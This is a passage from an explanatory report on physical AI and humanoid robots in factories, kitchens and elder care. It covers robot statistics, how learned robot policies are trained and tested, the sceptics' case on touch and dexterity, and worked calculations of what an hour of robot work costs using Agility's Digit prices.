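# Physical AI and robots in manufacturing, food service and elder care: the economic case and the obstacles to deployment

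## What physical AI is and why these three sectors

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a machine, usually a robot. Researchers also call it embodied AI. Unlike a chatbot, it moves a gripper, a wheel or a leg. Most robots at work today are not physical AI, because engineers programmed their movements step by step in advance. The companies that build and finance physical AI expect it to take over much of the manual work in factories, restaurant kitchens and care homes.

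The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, in idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), names a shortage of skilled workers and ageing populations among the pressures that turn companies towards robots. Ageing raises the number of people who need elder care and shrinks the number who can provide it. The three sectors are also useful to compare because their surroundings range from highly ordered to hardly ordered at all, and a robot that does well in one may be useless in another.

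### Fixed motions and learned policies

The arm that welds car bodies is a familiar example of a programmed robot. An engineer specifies a sequence of positions, a conveyor brings each body to the same spot, and the arm repeats the sequence thousands of times. Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, treats welding a car body to a fraction of a millimetre as a solved problem. Much of that precision comes from the setup around the arm. If a body arrives five centimetres out of place, the arm welds the wrong spot unless an engineer foresaw the case and added a sensor and a rule for it.

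A robot can't fold towels by following a fixed list of positions, because a towel pulled from a laundry basket never lies the same way twice. It needs a learned policy, a model that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Developers train the policy on many examples of the task, and it then produces movements for a towel and a table that weren't in those examples.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested how well its machines work in unfamiliar places by trying them in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that Figure trained without its dataset of human behaviour. The improvement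 is good evidence that skill can carry over to unfamiliar places, at least on Figure's own test, but a robot that fails 44% of the time is still a long way from doing useful work.

One robot can use both approaches. Asséo describes Figure's control software as three layers: one for balance, one that turns perception into actions such as grasping, and one that plans in unfamiliar situations. For the balance layer, Figure says that a single learned model with 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Engineers can't read those parameters line by line, as they could the code, to find out why a robot stumbled.

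### The kinds of robot, and how many there are

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard yearly count of the world's robots and takes most of its definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IFR's *Industrial Robots* adopts the ISO definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes of movement, for automation in an industrial setting. In practice this nearly always means a robotic arm. IFR defines "reprogrammable" as meaning that a user can change the motions without physically altering the machine.

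That flexibility goes mostly unused. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that most robots in service repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Most also work apart from people, traditionally behind a fence. The exceptions are collaborative robots, or cobots, which have padding, rounded edges and force sensors so that workers can share their space. About a tenth of the industrial robots installed in 2022 were cobots.

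Industrial robots are by far the most established kind. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in use reached 5 million in 2025, more than double the figure seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024. China installed 354,000 of those, or 59%, and the United States came second with almost 38,500.

A dedicated machine, such as a commercial dishwasher or a line that drops measured portions of rice and vegetables into bowls, does one task or a narrow family of tasks and cannot be reprogrammed for others. The IFR's headline totals cover multipurpose robots and largely exclude this equipment, so they understate how far automation has already gone. Enthusiasts for general-purpose robots also tend to overlook competition from dedicated machines. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, has built his industrial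 AI company Atoms on the idea that industrial work calls for machines with one specialised job, and that humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments". *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $1.7 billion investment in the company.

Service robots do useful work outside industrial automation. The IFR classes them as professional if they need a trained operator, like a floor cleaner for a railway station, and as consumer robots if they do not, like a household vacuum cleaner. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half, 117,500, moved goods. Hospitality was the second-largest group, but most of its robots guide visitors, give information or carry a video link, so its size does not show how many robots cook. These figures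 come from 238 suppliers and the IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher.

The categories in IFR's *World Robotics* fit food service and elder care badly. The report counts care robots as consumer robots if a layperson can use them, even in a retirement home, and it treats a professional caregiver without robot training as a layperson. A meal-assistance arm in a nursing home therefore falls in the same total as vacuum cleaners, 34.2 million units in 2025. If the device requires training, it falls in the medical category instead. A factory-type arm that does a service job, as it might in a restaurant kitchen, counts toward both the industrial and the service statistics. The main totals don't show how many robots work in elder care or in kitchens.

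Humanoids draw the most attention. The IFR counted them for the first time this year and found that suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size ones, taller than 140 centimetres, in 2025. Factories installed more than 85 industrial robots for each of them. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) explains that a robot must look human-like and operate autonomously in surroundings meant for people to be counted, but need not have legs. The autonomy requirement is loose, since the IFR notes that current uses often depend on teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. ISO's vocabulary classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

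Not all 7,000 robots were at work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many were bought by research institutions and by companies that wanted data to train AI models. Carmakers, among the earliest industrial customers, were running pilots with a handful or a few dozen robots in their plants.

### How the three workplaces differ

How hard a workplace is for a robot depends mostly on how ordered the surroundings are, how much the objects vary, whether the robot must touch people, and how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

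| | Factory | Restaurant kitchen | Elder care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the surroundings | High: fixed layout, often arranged around the machines | Medium: fixed equipment, but tight space and staff always on the move | Low: residents' own rooms, furniture and belongings |
| Variation in objects | Low on an assembly line, higher where parts and packaging change | High: soft, wet and irregular food, and menus that change | High: bedding, clothes, cups, walking aids |
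| Contact with people | Little | None in the cooking itself, but staff stand within reach | Constant in washing, dressing and lifting |
| Cost of an error | Scrap, a stopped line, sometimes an injury | Wasted food and late orders; at worst a burn or contaminated food | At worst a fall, an injury or a death |

Asséo orders workplaces in much the same way, as four settings that robots enter in turn: the factory, the warehouse, commercial spaces such as supermarkets and hospitals, and finally the home. A restaurant kitchen roughly fits the third setting. A care home belongs partly to the third and partly to the fourth, because its corridors resemble a hospital's and its bedrooms resemble those in a home.

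The orderly conditions described in the factory column are those of the assembly line, but a good deal of factory work happens elsewhere, in unpacking, sorting, feeding machines and moving stock. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, stresses how much varies on an ordinary factory or warehouse floor: objects turn up in unexpected positions, suppliers change their packaging, and people step into aisles. Conventional robots have already taken over much of the orderly work, so a disproportionate share of the factory work left for physical AI is less predictable.

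Disorder is only part of the difficulty in elder care. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study of American jobs by the AI company Anthropic, rates driving and warehouse work as highly exposed to the robots now on sale. It rates nursing as barely exposed, because today's robots can do little of a nurse's work even in highly controlled settings. If that is right, rebuilding a care home to suit robots would not solve the problem, because the robots would still lack the abilities needed to handle people.

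The consequences of mistakes also differ by sector. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes, which could be expensive in a factory and fatal in a hospital. The same success rate can therefore be tolerable in one sector and disqualifying in another, so a percentage from a demonstration means little unless it is clear where the robot will work.

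All this concerns the typical hands-on work of each sector, but every sector includes other tasks. Care home staff also collect laundry, restock cupboards and carry trays. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids mainly fetch and carry, leaving staff time for meals and conversation with the residents. A robot that carries linen down a corridor at night has more in common with a warehouse cart than with a nurse, so it makes more sense to sort by task first and by sector second.

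### The claim in five steps

The claim that physical AI will reshape these sectors sounds like a single prediction. It is really five, and for any given job all of them have to hold:

1. Robots can learn the tasks that make up the job.
2. Their work costs less than the wages of the people who do it now, for the same output.
3. They are reliable enough to run without constant rescue, and safe enough for the people around them.
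4. Workplaces adopt them.
5. Work that people do passes to the machines. Economists call this displacement, and it can happen whether or not total employment falls.

Evidence for one step is often presented as evidence for the whole claim. A video of a robot folding a shirt shows at most that the robot has learned to fold that shirt on that table. The gap between being able to do a task and doing it at a competitive cost can also be large. Anthropic's study finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

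The steps also depend on one another. Minevich cites hourly robot costs from $2 to more than $35, and attributes the range largely to what each estimate includes and how many productive hours the robot works. A robot that needs an engineer whenever something moves is unreliable and therefore expensive. Even where robots make economic sense, adoption can stall because of regulation or people's preferences, which Anthropic lists as separate barriers. Adoption also does not necessarily displace workers. For example, a care home may buy a robot to cover a post it has failed to fill for a year.

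Most of the people who make the claim have a financial interest in it. Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* reports that the chief executive of Neura Robotics, a German robot maker, expects robots to take over every physical task within two to five years. Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had begun early production of its Optimus humanoid on a line with a planned capacity of a million a year. At full speed, the line would match the world's 2025 humanoid sales in under three days. Asséo calls physical AI "the real AI revolution", and discloses that he invests in the field and helps to sell robots in Europe. Governments back it too. IFR's *Press Releases* describe a Chinese five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 that puts robotics at the heart of the country's industrial system.

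The IFR, which represents robot makers, says that humanoids still lack a strong business case, particularly in industrial settings. In *Humanoid Robots* (2025), it expected them to complement existing types of robot, not replace them. Rachman and colleagues call forecasts of millions or billions of adaptable robots "wildly speculative". In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues recall a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised in 2005 that every household would have one by 2020. Even so, they think evidence is now mounting that general-purpose robots are coming. Their concern is that people stop listening after so many false alarms.

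## How robots learn physical tasks, and which tasks stay hard

Whether robots can learn the tasks that make up a job depends on how engineers train the policy, the function that chooses a robot's movements. The policy π takes an observation o (the latest camera images and joint positions) and a context c (an instruction such as "clear the table") and returns a, the next short stretch of movement. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the movements in recorded examples as likely as possible, by maximizing the average of log π(a | o, c). Developers differ mainly in where they get the examples, and that choice determines much of what the robot can do.

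### How developers build a policy

The most direct source of training data is teleoperation, in which a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the movement that followed while a person operates the robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the usual practice. The operator either moves one copy of the robot by hand while a second copy mirrors it, or wears a virtual-reality headset, and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The recordings fit the robot exactly because they come from its own cameras and joints, but they are slow to gather because every hour of data requires both a person and a robot. Figure's first version of Helix, the software that controls its humanoids, learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation, according to Alex Knowledge Base's *Helix*.

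Video of people is far easier to collect than teleoperation data. Figure pays contributors to film themselves doing chores and jobs through an app called Index. When the company announced the app, contributors were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. Each 1,000 hours covers 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, and software removes poor clips and near-duplicates to maintain that variety. Runway, a New York company best known for generating video, also trained its robot model mainly on film of people rather than teleoperation, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026).

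Film of a person doing a task shows how the hand moved but not how hard it pressed. *Human motion data for humanoid robot training*, a guide from Uthana, a company that promotes such data, lists forces and touch signals among the things the data lacks. It concludes that developers still need demonstrations on the robot itself for work that involves a lot of contact.

In simulation, many virtual robots practise at once inside a physics program. Figure used this method to train a model for balance. Its engineers ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied properties such as the grip of the floor, so that the model would not depend on one exact value. They trained the model to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Simulation suits balance because engineers know the robot's body precisely, while an object such as a crumpled towel is much harder to simulate.

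A vision-language-action model can draw on all these kinds of data. Developers start from a model that has learned from web data how pictures and words relate, then train it to output movements. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes one such model from the American company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, most of them in a part that began as Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A smaller part plans movements 50 steps at a time, which is one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a newer plan, so it can react when an object slips.

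Bad examples used to be a problem because a model trained on both good and bad attempts tends to average them. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so they could train on failures too. When running the robot, they set quality to 5 and mistakes to "false". Without these labels, the model completed fewer tasks per hour.

Some of the recordings came from reinforcement learning, in which a robot attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens the movements that led to success. Physical Intelligence had used it to train specialist models for espresso, box building and laundry. π0.7 matched these specialists without extra training for any single task, partly because it had learned from their recorded attempts.

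In the last stage of training, a person corrects the robot by talking it through something new, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The developers then use that coaching to train the part of the system that issues instructions, so that the robot can do the task alone. Companies can also adapt the models to their own machines. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own data and adjust a model to their application. This suggests that a general model still needs local data before it is useful at a given site.

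### Three layers at work

Helix 02, the Figure system with separate layers for balance, movement and reasoning, combines several of these methods. The reasoning layer takes in the scene and an instruction and outputs a goal. The movement layer turns the goal into target positions for every joint 200 times a second, using cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the current pose of the body. The balance layer, which is the model from the simulator, converts those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. The layers run at different speeds because a robot can take a fraction of a second to work out what "carry the bowls to the counter" requires, but it will fall over if a balance correction takes that long.

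Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* shows a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes, without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure did not report an error rate or the number of attempts. This is a serious omission for a long task because errors compound. A robot that performs each action correctly 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes all 61 only 54% of the time (0.99^61). Long tasks become practical only if the robot can notice a failed grasp and try again.

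### What recent tests found

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) named generalisation, meaning correct performance in a new setting or with new objects, as the biggest challenge in robotics. In September 2026, Figure published a test of generalisation in 30 homes for its model Helix 2.5. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) describes the method. Figure collected no data in the homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training data for the chores. Before the attempts, staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and pulled the beds apart. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The comparison model had the same design, training on the three chores and tests, but had never learned from the Index videos.

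| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

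Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but its own counts work out to 8.3%. The video training was the only difference, so it very probably produced the gain.

Counting only whole tasks as successes makes the robots look worse at single movements than they are. If each toy or towel were an independent attempt, a 40% success rate for a full set of 14 toys would imply about 94% per toy, or roughly one failure in sixteen, and a 62% rate for four towels would imply about 89% per towel.

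The homes and objects were unfamiliar, but Figure had trained all three chores elsewhere and used a separate policy for each, so the test doesn't show whether the robot could do a chore it had never learned. The robot was also slow. The rules allowed three minutes per towel, and 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) notes that four towels took more than five minutes in Figure's video. But a new site now needs much less preparation. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5, with half the task-specific data, matched across 30 unfamiliar homes the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site where it had trained. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) adds that performance improved consistently as Figure added Index data, which is the company's reason for committing $3.5 billion to computing.

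Physical Intelligence tested other kinds of novelty. Ai and colleagues gave its π0.7 model sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data, and the model followed far more of the instructions than the company's two earlier models did. They also had it fold T-shirts with a pair of arms longer and much heavier than those that supplied most of the data. No one had trained that robot on laundry, but it did as well as expert operators steering it on their first attempt. Like Figure, the company ran these tests itself. It gave credit for each step when scoring instructions, so that score can't be compared with Figure's 56%.

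Results from different laboratories are hard to compare. *Humanoid Everyday* (2025), a public collection of recordings covering 260 humanoid tasks, cites the lack of a common evaluation standard as one reason for its creation. Scores on shared tests are modest. At the start of December 2026, the leading model on the RoboDojo-Sim ranking averaged a 36.05% success rate across tasks, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). On another test, MolmoSpaces, π0.5 scored 20.5% and a compressed version of it scored 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Commercial results lag too. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, quotes the company as saying that real-world applications "are not easy".

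### Touch, and the sceptics' case

Robots can handle towels and toys mostly by sight. Holson observes that folding needs little force at the wrist, works with a simple pinch grip and tolerates errors of one to three centimetres. Many other manual tasks require more force, dexterity or precision.

Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and needed about four times as long, though her eyesight and muscles were unaffected. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, which is how people hold a wet glass without dropping or crushing it. Workers rely on the same sense when they push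 a connector in until it clicks, or find the right part in a bin they can't see into.

This is the basis of the best-known sceptical case, which Brooks published in September 2025. His companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robots Baxter and Sawyer, and his current one builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors. He accepts that learning from masses of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that engineers in those fields already knew how to capture the signal that matters. A century of telephone engineering, for example, had established what a listener needs to hear. Touch has no established method for recording, storing or playing it back. Brooks therefore argues that video lacks the data robots most need, and that training on more of it will not fill the gap. He calls the belief that humanoids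 will replace people in manual jobs at any time within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and puts the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away.

Later evidence goes against Brooks's claim that robot hands which perform one task well in a video hardly generalise beyond it. Helix 2.5 did three chores in 30 homes that were new to it, largely because of what it had learned from video. None of those chores depends on fine touch, though, so the result doesn't contradict his central point about touch.

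Helix 02 is more directly relevant. Its fingertip sensors detect a force of three grams, and Figure's videos show it taking a single pill from an organiser, pushing exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe and picking metal pieces from a jumbled box. These are the kind of tasks that Brooks had in mind, but Figure published no success rates for them. Figure's decision to add touch sensors lends some support to his view that cameras alone are not enough. An earlier version of Helix already used force measurements to handle parcels, according to Figure's *Scaling Helix*. On balance, robots have learned to use sight-guided skills in new places sooner than Brooks expected, but the public evidence for work that depends on touch is still mostly video.

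### Other reasons that tasks stay hard

Soft objects are hard to handle even when touch matters little, because they keep changing shape. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit descriptions of such items brittle and unreliable. The company's control policy instead maps images directly to movement, which works for towels. Slippery or easily crushed objects, such as an oily hose or a ripe tomato, also require the right grip force, so touch matters again.

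Unusual events are difficult for robots because the training data contain few of them. A thousand hours of recordings may not include a single carton bursting or a colleague reaching across the robot. Sacra's *Figure AI* reports that Figure's robots pause and ask for clarification when uncertain. This helps only if the software detects the uncertainty and a person is near enough to answer.

Data on force and touch are the scarcest kind, because video can't provide them. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has tried another way of recording them, which Brooks praises. A person wears a glove with a robot hand mounted parallel to their own, about ten centimetres away, and does the task with the robot hand. Its sensors record the contact, while the wearer feels some of the resistance in the finger joints. This method collects data much more slowly than Index, which, according to Fox, has roughly 90,000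 people a week film themselves.

Finally, robot hands wear out. Brooks maintains that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use. This is one experienced manufacturer's judgement from 2025, with no endurance figures behind it, and hands may have improved since. Factories instead rely on suction cups and on grippers with two parallel jaws, of which the German supplier Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties. Buyers considering a robot with fingers should ask the seller how many working hours a hand lasts and what a new one costs.

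### For and against the human form

Figure's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes, describes a choice between "millions of different types of robots" and a single humanoid that serves millions of tasks. Doors, shelves, tools and stairs already fit the human body, so a humanoid could in principle start work without changes to the workplace. It can also use its whole body, as in the dishwasher video, where the robot shuts a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot because its hands are full. Figure's *Project Go-Big* adds that a robot with a human viewpoint and human joints can learn directly from film of people.

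Physical Intelligence's results weaken that last argument. π0.7 also learned partly from human video, and it runs on arms with two-jaw grippers, some on fixed bases and others on mobile ones. With those grippers it made a peanut butter sandwich, peeled vegetables and turned a shirt inside out, at least in large part. Ai and colleagues scored these tasks by progress, not completion. If a model's skill can transfer between robots, a buyer can choose the body that suits the site.

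A walking robot also uses energy just to stay upright and can fall on someone, and Brooks advises people to keep three metres away from a full-size one. Figure's current model carries up to 20 kilograms and runs for five hours on a charge, according to Fox, whereas a fixed arm draws mains power and never has to balance. Brooks expects humanoids to acquire wheels and simple grippers over the next fifteen years but still be called humanoids. This seems likely in factories, which have flat floors. The case for legs is stronger in homes, which have stairs and the narrow gaps between furniture that Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* mentions.

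### Choosing a machine task by task

Few robots could do everything a worker does, and none has to. A useful approach is to list and time each task the worker does over a whole shift, including the small ones that job descriptions leave out, and then score each task from 1 to 3 on four criteria.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Same object, same place | Same object, but its position changes | Objects or surroundings change without notice |
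| Contact | Pick up and put down | Line up or fit | Press with the right force, or work by feel |
| Speed | Over a minute per item | 10 to 60 seconds | Under 10 seconds |
| Cost of error | Try again | Scrap or a short stop | Injury, a long stop or a hidden defect |

A dedicated machine suits a task with high speed and no variation, provided the product will stay the same long enough to pay for the machine. It can also handle demanding contact, because its builder can design the tool around one known part. An arm suits a task that scores 1 or 2 on variation and no more than 2 on contact, with a fixed program if nothing moves and a camera or a learned policy if things do. A humanoid, or a wheeled robot with two arms, is worth a trial when variation is high, contact and cost of error are low, and the work is spread over several spots that the owner can't rearrange. If variation is 2 or 3 and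 either contact or cost of error scores 3, a person should keep doing the task for now.

The scores only produce a shortlist. The seller still has to show a success rate on similar objects at a similar site, over enough trials for the rate to be reliable.

Loading sheet metal at a car plant is a good example because humanoids have done it. Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* reports that Figure's robots positioned sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg. Sacra's profile of Figure puts the total at over 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Suppose a worker at a similar station loads 72 parts an hour at 30 seconds each and has some other duties. The remaining times and all the scores are illustrative.

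| Task | Minutes per hour | Variation | Contact | Speed | Cost of error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift parts from a rack and set them in the welding fixture | 36 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Arm with a camera |
| Bring full racks, remove empty ones | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Self-driving cart |
| Press rubber plugs into holes | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Dedicated machine |
| Look for dents and badly seated parts | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Person |
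| Free stuck parts, restart after a stop | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Person |

A humanoid could handle both the loading and the racks, which together take 44 minutes of the hour. The best argument for using one here is that it would replace both an arm and a cart without changes to the station. It makes the most sense in a plant that changes its layout often or can't spare the floor space for an arm. In other plants, the arm and the cart are the safer purchase because neither needs to balance and the arm can work with a gripper that factories have used for decades.

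Either way, each station still needs a person for eight minutes of every hour. One worker could cover at most seven such stations, and fewer in practice, because parts can jam on several stations at once. A plant that automates only one station still needs someone nearby for those eight minutes, so it saves a job only if that person has other work in between.

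## Working out what an hour of robot work costs

The price of a robot is a poor guide to what its work costs. A $200,000 machine that runs day and night can cost less per hour of work than a $90,000 one that runs one day a week. Buyers need to know what it costs a robot to do the work a trained person does in an hour, because they can compare that figure directly with a wage.

### The formula

The calculation divides everything the robot costs in a year by the amount of work it does in that year:

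cost of an hour's work = (machine + integration + maintenance + software + supervision) ÷ (hours worked × relative output)

Relative output is the robot's output per hour divided by a trained worker's on the same task. Figure's robot, for example, took more than five minutes to do four towels. A person who takes 20 seconds per towel finishes in 80 seconds, so the robot's relative output is about a quarter, and it does in an hour what the person does in about 15 minutes.

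The wage to compare with is the fully loaded wage: pay plus taxes, benefits, recruitment and the other costs of employing someone for an hour. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even point, the number of hours a year above which the robot is cheaper:

break-even hours = yearly cost ÷ (fully loaded wage × relative output)

Sellers' figures often omit part of the calculation.

| Term | What belongs in it | What quotes tend to leave out |
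|---|---|---|
| Machine | Price minus resale value, divided by years of use, plus interest | The interest, and sometimes the machine itself |
| Integration | Delivery, tooling, layout changes, software links, safety work, training | The customer's own staff time and lost production |
| Maintenance | Servicing, spare parts, batteries, hands | Parts that wear out fast |
| Software | Licences, updates, fleet management | Retraining when the product or layout changes |
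| Supervision | Wages of people who watch, rescue or steer the robot | Usually all of it |
| Hours worked | Hours in which the robot has work and does it | Charging, waiting, breakdowns, slow seasons |
| Relative output | Robot's output per hour compared with a trained worker's | Any measurement; the quote assumes 1 |

*Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the German consultancy Roland Berger, reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use, which supports Brooks's view of them. If a pair cost $10,000 and lasted a year, it would add $5 to the cost of each hour the robot worked on a single shift.

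Increasing a robot's working hours can also raise its maintenance costs. Roland Berger puts the running time of current humanoids at two to eight hours per charge, and warns that charging in 30 to 60 minutes shortens the battery's life. A site that charges its robots quickly to gain working hours will therefore have to replace their batteries more often.

### Agility's prices

The best public figures come from Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoid robot, Digit, moves plastic totes in warehouses and factories. In 2026 Agility merged with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell company created to take another firm public. The S-4, a registration document required by the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the merger, includes prices for the next Digit, which customers cannot get until 2027.

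A buyer pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, as Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, sets out. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, the total is:

$200,000 + $20,000 + (5 × $36,000) = $400,000, or $80,000 a year

At $80,000 a year, the robot costs $40 an hour if it works one shift, which is roughly 2,000 hours a year, and $20 an hour if it works two. Minevich gives Agility's own benchmark for a worker as $30 an hour, fully loaded. To match that, the robot would have to work about 2,670 hours a year ($80,000 ÷ $30), a third more than one shift provides.

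These costs hold only if Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, a relative output of 0.5. The cost of an hour's work then doubles to $80 on one shift and $40 on two, and break-even rises to about 5,330 hours a year, or 103 hours a week. Few workplaces could keep a robot busy that long, apart from factories and warehouses that run nearly around the clock.

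JPMorgan's ratio is a general estimate for humanoids, and Digit may do better or worse. Outsiders can't check because, according to *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026), Agility sets targets separately for each customer and has not published how many totes Digit moves in an hour. A buyer can measure relative output in a trial by counting what the robot and an experienced worker each finish over the same full week, including stoppages.

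The prices are illustrative too. Crowe notes Agility's caution that actual contracts, pricing and utilisation could differ. The filing includes one real sale, in which an investor in Agility ordered five robots for $1,050,000, or $210,000 each. Sankar (2026) points out in *Agility Robotics* that this is close to the list price. Because the buyer is an investor and not an ordinary customer, the sale shows only that someone has paid roughly this much.

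The calculation also changes when the robot takes over only part of a job. At the sheet-metal station described earlier, a humanoid could do 44 minutes of each hour's work. If the plant can use the worker's freed time, the robot replaces $22 of labour an hour instead of $30, so break-even is about 3,640 hours even if it works as fast as a person.

### Renting instead of buying

Agility also offers Digit as robots-as-a-service, where the customer pays a periodic fee for the robot, its software and its maintenance while the maker keeps ownership. The logistics company GXO signed such an agreement for multiple years in June 2024, after a pilot that began in late 2023, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

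Agility charges about $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Spreading that fee over five years adds $5,000 a year and brings the total to $107,000. An hour of robot work costs about $53.50 if the robot works one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, and $26.75 if it works two. At a $30 hourly wage, the robot breaks even at about 3,570 hours a year.

Rojas gives slightly different results because he uses exact schedules. At 40 hours a week all year, the rented robot costs about $51 an hour. On two 10-hour shifts six days a week, it costs about $17. It costs less than Agility's benchmark, which he gives as $30.50 an hour, from about 68 hours a week. If two robots are needed to match one worker, renting them breaks even with a $30 wage at about 7,130 hours a year, or more than 19 hours every day. Renting robots with half a worker's output therefore makes no economic sense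 at this wage.

Over five years the rental costs $535,000, or $135,000 more than buying. The comparison looks different over three years, which is the length of the rental contract behind Agility's only large order:

- Renting for three years: $25,000 + (3 × $102,000) = $331,000
- Buying, running the robot for three years and scrapping it: $200,000 + $20,000 + (3 × $36,000) = $328,000

The two are almost equal, so renting is cheaper for anyone who expects to give up the robot within three years, and buying is cheaper for anyone who will keep it longer or can resell it. The choice depends largely on how quickly humanoids become obsolete. Sankar notes that Agility took a $2.8 million write-down in 2025 on equipment that was mostly robots already placed with customers. The filing doesn't identify what lost its value, but he suspects that older robots were written off before the end of their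 five years. A three-year rental leaves the risk of early obsolescence with Agility.

The customer still bears the risk of idle time, because the fee is the same whether the robot runs one shift or three. Sankar expects a customer whose site runs only one shift in February to pay for three years and not sign up for a fourth. Pricing by the hour would move that risk to the maker. Live in the Future's *BMW Is Paying $25 an Hour for a Robot* (2026) reports an hourly contract at BMW. Live in the Future is a minor site and gives few details, so the report is better treated as a sign that hourly pricing exists than as evidence of the going rate. Even with an hourly price, a buyer needs to know how much the robot produces compared with a worker. At $25 an hour, a robot with half a worker's output costs $50 for the work a person does in an hour.

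Large customers may also get better terms than the list price. The order for 1,000 robots works out at about $100,000 per robot a year, almost the full rate, but Agility is giving the buyer warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) as the robots go into service. Whatever the warrants turn out to be worth lowers the buyer's real price, and a small customer may not get the same terms.

### What interventions add

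Agility's price list does not list a price for supervision. Every intervention, when a person must correct, restart or replace the robot, costs money because the person stops other work and the robot stops producing.

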